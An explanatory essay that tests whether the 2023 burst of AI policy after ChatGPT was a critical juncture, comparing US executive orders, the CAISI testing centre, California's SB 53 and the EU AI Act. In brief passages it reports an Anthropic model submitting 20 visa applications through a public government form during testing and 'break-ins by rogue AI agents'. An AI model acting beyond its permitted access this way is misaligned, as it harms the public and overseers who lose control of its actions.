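# Was the 2023 surge in AI policy after ChatGPT a critical juncture?

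## What a critical juncture is and how to test for one

In political science, a critical juncture is a relatively short period in which actors' choices are much likelier than usual to affect a later outcome. The term belongs to historical institutionalism, the branch of the discipline that explains laws, agencies and party systems by their history. Some writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed it for the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, after which several governments issued or agreed new AI policies in quick succession. That burst of policy, the 2023 surge, ran from ChatGPT's release to the political deal on the European Union's AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) and Neuron Makers' *The Year of Governance* supply the dates:

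- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public, free of charge.
- March 2023: The British government publishes a white paper on regulating AI.
- March 2023: An open letter urges policymakers to speed up AI governance.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden issues Executive Order 14110, which directs US federal agencies on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration at the first AI Safety Summit. Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes, government bodies to test advanced models, at about the same time.
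- 8 December 2023: EU negotiators reach a political deal on the AI Act.

### How writers on AI use the term

Gorham (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of AI's Fairy Tale Wish*, calls ChatGPT's release a "critical juncture" because it made AI's potential plain to ordinary people. This description refers to a change in public awareness, not to any law or agency.

Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, take their definition from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *Why Nations Fail*, where a critical juncture is a large shock that magnifies small existing differences between institutions. Their example from the book is the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's population, making labour scarce and raising wages. Serfdom grew stronger in the east, where lords used their power to cap pay, and feudalism weakened in the west, where they did not.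 Nagar and Eaves expect AI to drive institutions apart in the same way, because it touches many sectors, moves faster than law, reaches countries unequally and divides governments over what it is. They may well be right, but their account doesn't help to decide whether a particular order or summit in 2023 set a lasting course, because it treats the technology itself as the shock, covers nearly every institution in the world and describes divergence that is largely still to come.

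Other writers use related labels. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the launch of ChatGPT as a "focusing event". *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) calls it a "watershed moment", and at least has data from before and after the launch, with surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, writes of a "policy window" that turned out too small for the ambitions of the groups trying to use it. These are weaker claims than calling the launch a critical juncture, because a focusing event only has to draw attention and a policy window can close with little result.

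### Path dependence

Critical junctures matter because of path dependence, the process by which an early choice makes later departures from it progressively harder. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, quote an illustration from the economist Brian Arthur, in which cars arrive on an island all at once with no rule about which side to drive on. Each driver does better on the side that most others use, so a small early lead for one side grows until everyone drives there. Switching is then very difficult, even though both sides were equally good at the start.

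Laws and agencies become locked in through a similar process. Capoccia's handbook chapter *Critical Junctures*, citing the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, explains that when rules last and officials enforce them, people expect them to stay and so invest in skills, technology and organisations that fit them. Each investment makes the rules harder to replace. Where governments keep overturning rules, nobody invests in them, so the rules stay easy to overturn. Levitsky and Murillo were writing mainly about developing countries, but any rule that companies expect the next government to scrap has the same problem.

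Collier and Munck (2022), in the *Introduction* to their volume on critical junctures, hold that the effect must persist through its own mechanisms after the original cause has ceased, so a policy's survival alone does not prove lock-in. This condition is hard to apply to AI policy because the original cause has not ceased. Models have kept improving since 2022, and a government that regulates AI in 2026 may simply be responding to the models of 2026. David Waldner, a contributor to the same volume, calls the general problem a backdoor path, in which the supposed cause and the supposed effect look connected because they share a common cause.

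### Three definitions

In their 1991 study of eight Latin American countries, Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier defined a critical juncture as a period of significant change that typically happens differently in different countries and that the researcher expects to have left distinct legacies. James Mahoney, writing on Central America, defined it as a choice point at which actors adopt one of two or more options, after which returning to the starting point becomes steadily harder. Capoccia and Kelemen define critical junctures as relatively short periods with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest", compared with the periods before and after.

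Whether 2023 was a critical juncture depends on which of these definitions is used. Suppose a president issues an order and a successor cancels it before anyone has adapted to it. This would not be a critical juncture under Mahoney's definition, because returning to the start was easy, or under the Colliers', because the expected legacy never appeared. It could still be one under Capoccia and Kelemen's, provided that a lasting change had been realistically possible.

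Scholars also disagree about contingency, meaning how far things could have gone otherwise. Capoccia and Kelemen treat it as the core of the concept. García-Montoya and Mahoney (2019), in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, agree, and set two conditions for what they call a critical event. It must be unexpected under a well-specified theory or model, and it must be causally important. They count an event as causally important if it is substantially more than 50 percent of the way to being either necessary or sufficient for the outcome, and has more than a trivial degree of both necessity and sufficiency. A policy that was coming anyway fails this test however much it matters. Collier and Munck prefer to leave contingency out of the definition and have researchers establish how much of it there was in each case. Their caution is reasonable, but the stricter definition is more useful for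 a single recent episode, because anyone who calls the episode a critical juncture must then say what could have happened instead.

### Four demands on the evidence

Capoccia and Kelemen complain that most scholars use the term "critical juncture" casually, and they set four requirements for using it. The first is to name the unit of analysis, the particular institution for which a period is said to be critical. A period can transform a country's party system without changing its type of regime, so general upheaval does not show that a given institution went through a critical juncture. "AI governance" is far too broad a unit. US federal policy, EU law and the international summits each need a separate answer, and the answers may differ.

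The juncture must also be short relative to the process it starts. It may be sensible to treat a decade as a juncture when the outcome comes a century later, but it is absurd when the outcome comes one year later. Length also matters because the longer a period of openness lasts, the more likely the usual constraints are to return and begin to shape choices.

Some critical junctures are near misses, in which change was possible and considered but the old arrangement was restored. Leaving them out biases the sample. Several European democracies went through crises between the wars; some collapsed and some recovered, and a study of the collapses alone cannot show which decisions made the difference. But if researchers treat change as proof of a juncture and the absence of change as proof of a near miss, nothing could disprove the claim. To guard against this, Capoccia and Kelemen want the researcher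 to show with documentary evidence what options decision-makers had. They favour counterfactuals that change as little history as possible, such as the adoption of a policy that the relevant people considered and narrowly defeated.

Finally, they want researchers to focus on powerful actors. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and elsewhere, whereas on Arthur's island many small accidents settle the rule. Capoccia and Kelemen's model study is Henry Turner's book on January 1933, the month leading up to Hitler's appointment as German chancellor. Turner argues that a return to full democracy was already out of reach but that a military regime was still possible. He identifies hardly more than a dozen men whose decisions counted, and uses documents to show that they were free to decide otherwise.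 Nobody has yet had that kind of archive for the AI decisions of 2023, so conclusions about which alternatives people nearly chose have to be more tentative.

### What loosened the constraints, and what produced the result

In *What is a Critical Juncture?*, Soifer (2009) distinguishes two kinds of cause that accounts of 2023 tend to conflate. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints on what governments can do. Productive conditions are the decisions and pressures that produce a particular outcome once those constraints are loose. A juncture is critical if countries or institutions then diverge and something reinforces the divergence after the juncture closes.

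ChatGPT's popularity is a good candidate for a permissive condition. It had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, and politicians could hardly ignore it. But its popularity did not determine which policies people wanted. In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter called for regulators dedicated to AI, strict certification and rules on liability for harm. That same month, the British government proposed in a white paper to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, while conceding that developments such as ChatGPT might shift the balance. There is plenty of evidence that ChatGPT put AI on the agenda, but it is evidence only of a permissive condition.

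The size of a shock is a poor guide to its legacy. Sidney Tarrow, in a chapter that Collier and Munck summarise, compares the protests of the late 1960s in France, Italy and the United States. The French protests were the largest but left the fewest legacies, because a conservative reaction reversed most of the changes.

### Gradual change as the rival account

Institutions can also be transformed without a critical juncture. In layering, governments add new rules without removing the old ones. In conversion, they keep an institution but use it for different purposes. Capoccia accepts that researchers have documented both widely, and concludes that if people with power can keep reshaping an institution, the politics of its founding explain little about what it later becomes.

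A tipping point is another rival explanation, and it is easier to mistake for a critical juncture because the change looks sudden. A cause builds up over years until it passes a threshold, and then the outcome shifts fast. But the probability of that outcome was rising steadily, so there was no short period when a decision was especially likely to alter it. If AI was improving so steadily that some product was bound to alarm governments in the early 2020s, then ChatGPT's release was a tipping point for public attention. The policy choices that followed could still be critical, since alarmed governments could respond in different ways.

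Evidence from before ChatGPT's release supports the view that AI policy developed gradually. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 (Uuk 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). The US government restricted China's access to the most advanced computing chips in October 2022. China issued rules on "deep synthesis", a category of AI-generated content, five days before ChatGPT appeared. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) argued that the AI governance institutions of the coming years would create path dependencies, without tying this to any single event.

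Still, a long build-up does not rule out a critical juncture. Capoccia recounts Thomas Ertman's work on Britain's 1832 Reform Act, which let more people vote for Parliament. Demand for reform dated from the mid-eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling in good ones, but it produced no reform for decades. Ertman attributes the Act to decisions made between 1827 and 1835, above all those of the politicians Peel and Wellington. The question for 2023 is therefore whether the earlier activity would have led to the same rules anyway.

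### Scoring a juncture

Capoccia and Kelemen offer a formula for how critical a juncture was:

C = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ / T₀)

C is the criticalness of the juncture for one stated outcome. P₀ is the lowest probability of that outcome immediately before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is how long the juncture lasted, T₁ is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. A score below zero means the period was not a critical juncture for that outcome.

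The top of the fraction grows with the rise in probability. The bottom equals 1 when P₁ is 1 and grows as P₁ falls, so the fraction is larger when the outcome ends near certainty. P₀ is the lowest probability before or during the juncture, so that near misses can register. An old arrangement that nearly fell and then recovered shows a rise from that low point. The logarithm discounts time because events in the remote past would otherwise always score highest.

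They compare decisions taken years before an outcome, which raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, with decisions taken hours before, which raised it from 0.9 to 0.95. The fraction is 0.5 / 1.51, or about 0.33, for the early decisions and 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.05, for the late ones. The early decisions are therefore about seven times as critical before accounting for time. Invented durations can illustrate the time factor. If the early decisions took a month and the outcome came five years later, the factor is ln 60, about 4.1, and the score is about 1.4. If the late ones took an hour and the outcome came five hours later, the factor is ln 5, about 1.6, and the score is about 0.08.

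For the 2023 surge, the outcome we consider is an EU law that puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which the AI Act defines as models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. For illustration, we assume that the surge raised the probability of such a law from 0.1 to 0.6. The surge lasted about 12 months, though one could equally argue that the juncture ran until the Act entered into force in August 2024.

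| Juncture ends | Observed in | T₀ (months) | T₁ (months) | ln(T₁/T₀) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | December 2026 | 12 | 36 | 1.10 | 0.36 |
| December 2023 | December 2053 | 12 | 360 | 3.40 | 1.13 |
| August 2024 | December 2026 | 20 | 28 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

The score varies tenfold across the rows, although the policy and the assumed probabilities are the same in each. Ending the juncture eight months later cuts the score by more than two thirds. Before December 2024, the 12-month version would have scored below zero whatever governments had done, because less time had passed since the juncture than the juncture had lasted. The 20-month version would have stayed negative until April 2026. Turner's one-month juncture and the twelve-year regime that followed give a time factor of about 5. A low score for 2023 therefore partly reflects how little time has passed since the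 juncture. The 2053 row assumes that the law still exists then.

Capoccia and Kelemen call the model a "heuristic device" and do not want anyone to actually calculate such scores. Nobody can measure the probabilities, but the model is good for showing which assumption an argument depends on.

Collier and Munck describe how Kenneth Roberts met the same difficulty with recent events when he studied how the market reforms of the 1990s changed Latin American party systems. He had to recast his argument several times because the divergent results only began to show with the region's turn to the left in the early 2000s. Taylor Boas, in the same volume, thinks that it may be impossible to establish that a recent juncture's legacy will endure, but that narrower claims can still be tested. Roberts, for instance, could show early on that party alignments had not shifted incrementally, nor in the same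 way everywhere. For AI policy in 2026, the equivalent is to ask what has already been undone. *Introduction to Symposium on Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (2017) treats the framework as a set of hypotheses whose fit "must be demonstrated with great care".

### Two candidates for one outcome

Sometimes two periods are both plausible origins of the same institution. Capoccia and Kelemen use the history of EU law, which grew from a set of treaties into something close to a federal constitution, to show how to choose between them. One candidate is the negotiation of the Treaty of Rome of 1958, whose Article 177 let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, and the negotiators could easily have left it out. The governments did not foresee its effect. Its use became self-reinforcing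 because references gave the court cases, the cases gave it precedents, and national judges and litigants found the court a useful ally at home.

The other candidate is the pair of rulings in 1963 and 1964 in which the court declared that European law gives individuals rights in national courts and overrides conflicting national law. These rulings were indispensable to what followed. But national courts and governments accepted them only gradually, and not across the whole bloc until 1979, so the juncture lasted sixteen years. The court also had a lasting interest in such doctrines and a steady supply of cases, so it might well have announced them later if it had not done so then. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore rank Article 177 well above the rulings.

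Candidate junctures can be compared only if the outcome being explained stays the same. The European Commission's 2021 proposal is a serious rival to the 2023 surge as an explanation for why a broad EU law on AI exists. It is a weaker rival for explaining duties on general-purpose models because, as Uuk says, it dealt with applications and did not fully anticipate such models.

### Four questions for every case

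The test comes down to four questions, and each institution has to face all of them.

Testing for a critical juncture requires identifying the options that officials or legislators could have adopted at the time and what had loosened the constraints on their choices.

Testing for a critical juncture requires identifying what decision-makers chose and which alternatives they rejected. The evidence comes from drafts, votes and negotiating positions, and the best evidence concerns alternatives that lost narrowly.

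Testing for a critical juncture involves identifying what kept the choice in place. Possibilities include investments by companies and agencies, and veto points, which are stages at which some actor can block a change to existing rules. If only continuing worry about AI sustained the policy, it may have lasted for reasons other than path dependence.

One test is to check what remained of the 2023 policy surge in December 2026. An institute's surviving name does not show that it continued the same work, since a government can keep its staff and offices but give it a different job. A repealed rule can still have a lasting effect if later rules were built on it.

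## The US executive order, its revocation and what replaced it

In 2023 the US government had roughly four ways to respond to ChatGPT. Congress could create an agency to license powerful AI models or pass a narrower law. The White House could ask companies for voluntary promises. The president could also issue an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that has legal force if it rests on powers the president already holds.

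Licensing had some surprising supporters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of rules for advanced AI by the think tank CSIS, describes how openly OpenAI argued for the idea. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a plan for a licensing body, but Congress never voted on it. The White House had already obtained voluntary commitments in July from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to test their models before release.

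The realistic choice in 2023 was between voluntary promises alone and voluntary promises plus an executive order. Licensing doesn't count as an alternative that narrowly lost, because no licensing bill advanced far enough to be defeated.

### How Executive Order 14110 worked

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strongest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological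 weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Companies had to report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

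Nobody can be sure how dangerous a model will be before training it, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the general threshold, so the duty mostly concerned the next generation of models. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

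These provisions gave the government information but no power to block a model's release, even if a company reported alarming test results.

Biden could issue the order without a vote in Congress because it told his own officials to use powers that Congress had already granted. For the same reason, his successor could cancel it with a signature, whereas repealing a statute takes another statute. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, so for its last six months companies had little reason to base their plans on it.

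### What the revocation ended

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The revocation was item (ggg) in an order that cancelled a long list of Biden's policies, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

The revocation of the order ended the reporting duty. In 2024, Commerce had also proposed two sets of rules, one requiring quarterly reports from developers and the other requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Neither was final when Trump took office, and the revocation removed the instruction to write them.

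Revoking the order did not by itself cancel what agencies had already done under it. Trump addressed those actions three days later in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which directed his advisers to review them all and identify any that might obstruct American "dominance" in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, where the law allowed. Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

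For federal duties on AI developers, then, 2023 was not a critical juncture under either Mahoney's definition or the Colliers'. It could be a near miss only if a lasting federal rule was achievable, and the failure of licensing in Congress suggests that it wasn't.

### What survived inside the government

The revised memos, issued in April 2025, kept most of what they replaced. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), a comparison of the old and new memos by the think tank Brookings, found that every executive agency still had to name a chief AI officer, a post that at least 57 agencies had filled by July 2024. The revised memos also kept the governance boards inside agencies, the council of AI officers and the public inventories of how agencies use AI.

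Biden's budget office had set up separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety. Trump's budget office merged them into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies still had to test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and give people meaningful ways to intervene. The new memo dropped election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent from the listed examples, and it moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026. It was stricter in one respect, since agencies now had to disclose any waiver they granted.

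Most of the arrangements for overseeing federal agencies' use of AI date from the 2023 surge, but the principles come from an order that Trump signed in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT. Under that order, agencies' use of AI had to be lawful, purposeful, accurate and safe, according to Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government*. The order also started the inventories. Brookings sees a "through line" from it, which would mean the surge deserves little credit. But by Brookings' own account Biden established the chief AI officers, and his 2024 guidance imposed the first binding safeguards across the government.

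Some guidance on federal agencies' use of AI might have come without the surge. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress gave the budget office 270 days to issue it. The office missed that deadline by more than two years and issued the guidance in March 2024, under Biden's order. Without ChatGPT in the news, a slow administration might have taken even longer. The surge probably explains the timing and much of the content of the guidance, though some guidance was already required by law.

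Brookings also describes a plausible form of lock-in. Agencies had hired experts and set up review processes, and the new memo let them keep using both. This is the strongest federal legacy of 2023, but it concerns the government's own use of AI and puts no duties on the companies that develop it.

### The threshold moves to California

The order's 10²⁶ threshold survives in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, the same measure as in Biden's order. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used the figure. After the veto, state legislators moved from liability for harm towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious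 safety incidents to the state.

A threshold that Biden's order had adopted as a stopgap therefore became part of a California statute. The order's influence here is small, since legislators could have picked another threshold and the statute attaches different duties to it. But undoing it now takes a vote by the state legislature, a federal law that overrides it or a court ruling.

Republicans in Washington first tried to block state AI laws through federal legislation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that in June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to require states to comply if they wanted certain federal broadband funds. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state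 AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. The order again used broadband money as leverage. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration had placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned its attention towards national security and foreign models.

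This was only a partial conversion, because much of the work continued. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026), citing two people familiar with the centre, reported that CAISI was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also kept its 2024 agreements, which officials had renegotiated to fit Trump's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

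CAISI had little protection. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

In between, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* on 9 June 2026. His unnamed sources described a pause on public reports while officials carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded to the report by writing to two White House officials. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he cited CAISI's published findings of security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked the officials to let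 CAISI publish its research.

The pause was long. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. It had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials said that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre's allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

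No statute sets out CAISI's duties. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write them into law and raise the centre's funding to $20 million, but in December 2026 CAISI still depended on each administration's support.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate afterwards, above all among Trump's officials, who had dismissed the security risks for months. By early May the officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

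A draft executive order would then have given agencies 90 days to test new models. Trump postponed it hours before the planned announcement, CyberScoop reported. He signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* attributes much of the change to David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March but kept his influence. According to a source familiar with the talks, Sacks got the testing period cut to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. He and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, also pushed for a clause against licensing.

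The final text, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gave national security agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The section rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

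| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Above 10²⁶ training operations, until Commerce set other criteria | Above a classified level of cyber capability |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What developers provide | Reports, including their own test results | Access to the model |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Lead agencies | Commerce | Treasury, NSA, cybersecurity agency |

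The 2026 scheme could give the government better evidence because its own experts can examine the model rather than read a company's account of it, but a developer can refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if big companies stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside check, and that nobody has published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

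*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline. The White House had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Compulsion outside the order

In June, just after officials had disclaimed any licensing power, the administration forced Anthropic to disable a new model on security grounds. Sy and Hudgins, reporting for the American broadcaster PBS, called the move unprecedented. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, using export controls. Transformer describes the real process as a struggle among people the president listens to, in which CAISI tested the model but had little influence on the result. The bar on licensing applies only to one section of Executive Order 14409 and did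 not limit the government's powers under other laws.

In October the White House went further, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form during testing. AI companies must now disclose security incidents involving their models and fix them, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The White House called this an obligation but named no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Less than two years earlier, Trump's administration had cancelled another compulsory reporting duty, which covered training runs rather than incidents.

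### The bills in Congress

By December 2026, when Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least demanding. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The original would have taken precedence over some new state laws, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. Trahan's revised version would not override stronger ones, and it sets no binding federal safety standards.
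- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before an advanced model's release.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

Schiff's bill revives the idea that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023. None of the three bills is law, and unfinished bills lapse in January, when the new Congress meets and Democrats take over the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

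### Why government testing came back

One explanation is that the 2023 surge had already produced the idea and the staff. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out in May that much of what Trump's officials were considering, such as safety evaluations and reports on risky models, had been in the Biden-era rules that Trump cancelled. The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in the 2023 one. CAISI could sign three testing agreements within weeks of the Mythos announcement because it already had specialist staff and two earlier agreements to work from.

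The rival explanation is that events in 2026 created a new opening, and the timing favours it. Trump's officials inherited the testing staff in January 2025 and showed little interest in wider oversight for more than a year, then changed course within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The break-ins by rogue AI agents came only weeks before the framework was completed in August, so they help explain the autumn's measures more than the June order. A change of personnel might have shifted policy even without Mythos. Sacks left his post in late March, before the announcement, and Tech Brew describes the officials who took over his role, Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent, as more security-minded. But Sacks was still influential enough in May to weaken the order, which suggests that his departure alone had little effect.

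The design of the June order also suggests that the 2023 surge was not its main cause. If Biden's institute, now CAISI, had been the main influence, it would probably have led the new tests. Instead, Trump gave them to the NSA and other security agencies, left CAISI out of the text and, within about a week, had reportedly stopped it from publishing. It is hard to see why this administration would have issued the order without Mythos. The NSA could still have built classified hacking tests without the surge, though the agreements with companies would have taken longer.

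The spring of 2026 also meets Capoccia and Kelemen's standards of evidence better than 2023 does. The unit of analysis is narrow, and the period lasted about two months. A stricter draft came within hours of release, and reporters have named several of the people who fought over it. But 2026 has not had a lasting result so far. It mainly produced an executive order, a voluntary framework and a reporting mandate with no stated penalties, and the next president could drop all of them as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

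## The EU AI Act and the difficulty of undoing a statute

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, a law that binds companies in all 27 member states and can be changed only by another law. Much of it predates ChatGPT. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already sorted uses of AI into tiers by risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and required chatbots to disclose that they were machines. These tiers remain in the final Act, so the 2023 surge accounts only for what legislators added later, chiefly the duties on general-purpose AI models.

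### How general-purpose models entered the text

The 2021 proposal set rules according to a system's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. National governments, which meet in the Council of the EU, began to fill this gap before ChatGPT's release. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed covering general-purpose systems. The governments' ambassadors agreed a text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before the release, and ministers approved it on 6 December. The text would have applied the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt those duties.

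Some regulation of general-purpose AI was therefore probably coming anyway. The worked example of the criticalness formula used a pre-surge probability of 0.1 for such a law, which now looks low. Raising it to 0.4 would cut every score in that example by 60 percent.

The kind of duty changed in 2023. In June the European Parliament voted to regulate developers of "foundation models" (roughly, general-purpose models) regardless of how customers used them. Negotiators then had to merge the Parliament's text with the Council's. Spain, which by then chaired the Council, favoured stricter requirements for more powerful models, and the talks made progress on that basis until November, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

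### The French, German and Italian alternative

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace the duties on foundation models with "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Their joint paper, which TechInformed quotes, argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, developers would publish data sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Despite the word "mandatory", the code would bind only companies that signed up to it, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains. Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first.

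Taylor Wessing attributes the three governments' reversal to pressure from their domestic AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany both built foundation models.

The alternative came close to winning. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy represented about 47 percent, so they needed only one more government. Taylor Wessing warned at the time that the dispute could stop the whole Act from passing. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the requirements, and on 8 December the negotiators reached a deal that included binding duties. All 27 governments endorsed the final text in February 2024, and the Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46.

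Three named governments put a different policy in writing a few weeks before the decision, and they nearly had the votes to block the one that prevailed. Capoccia and Kelemen ask for documentary evidence of this kind, and the US case had nothing comparable in 2023. The three governments also got part of what they wanted. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House, that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements. The final Act also lets developers show that they comply by following a code of practice, which resembles the three governments' idea but has legal duties and fines behind it.

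### The duties agreed

Every developer of a general-purpose model must:

- write technical documentation, and give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first of these unless their model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Developers of such models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, secure the models against intruders and run tests that include simulated attacks.

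The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order and about half the outside estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, so it covered models already on sale in 2023. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's global annual turnover.

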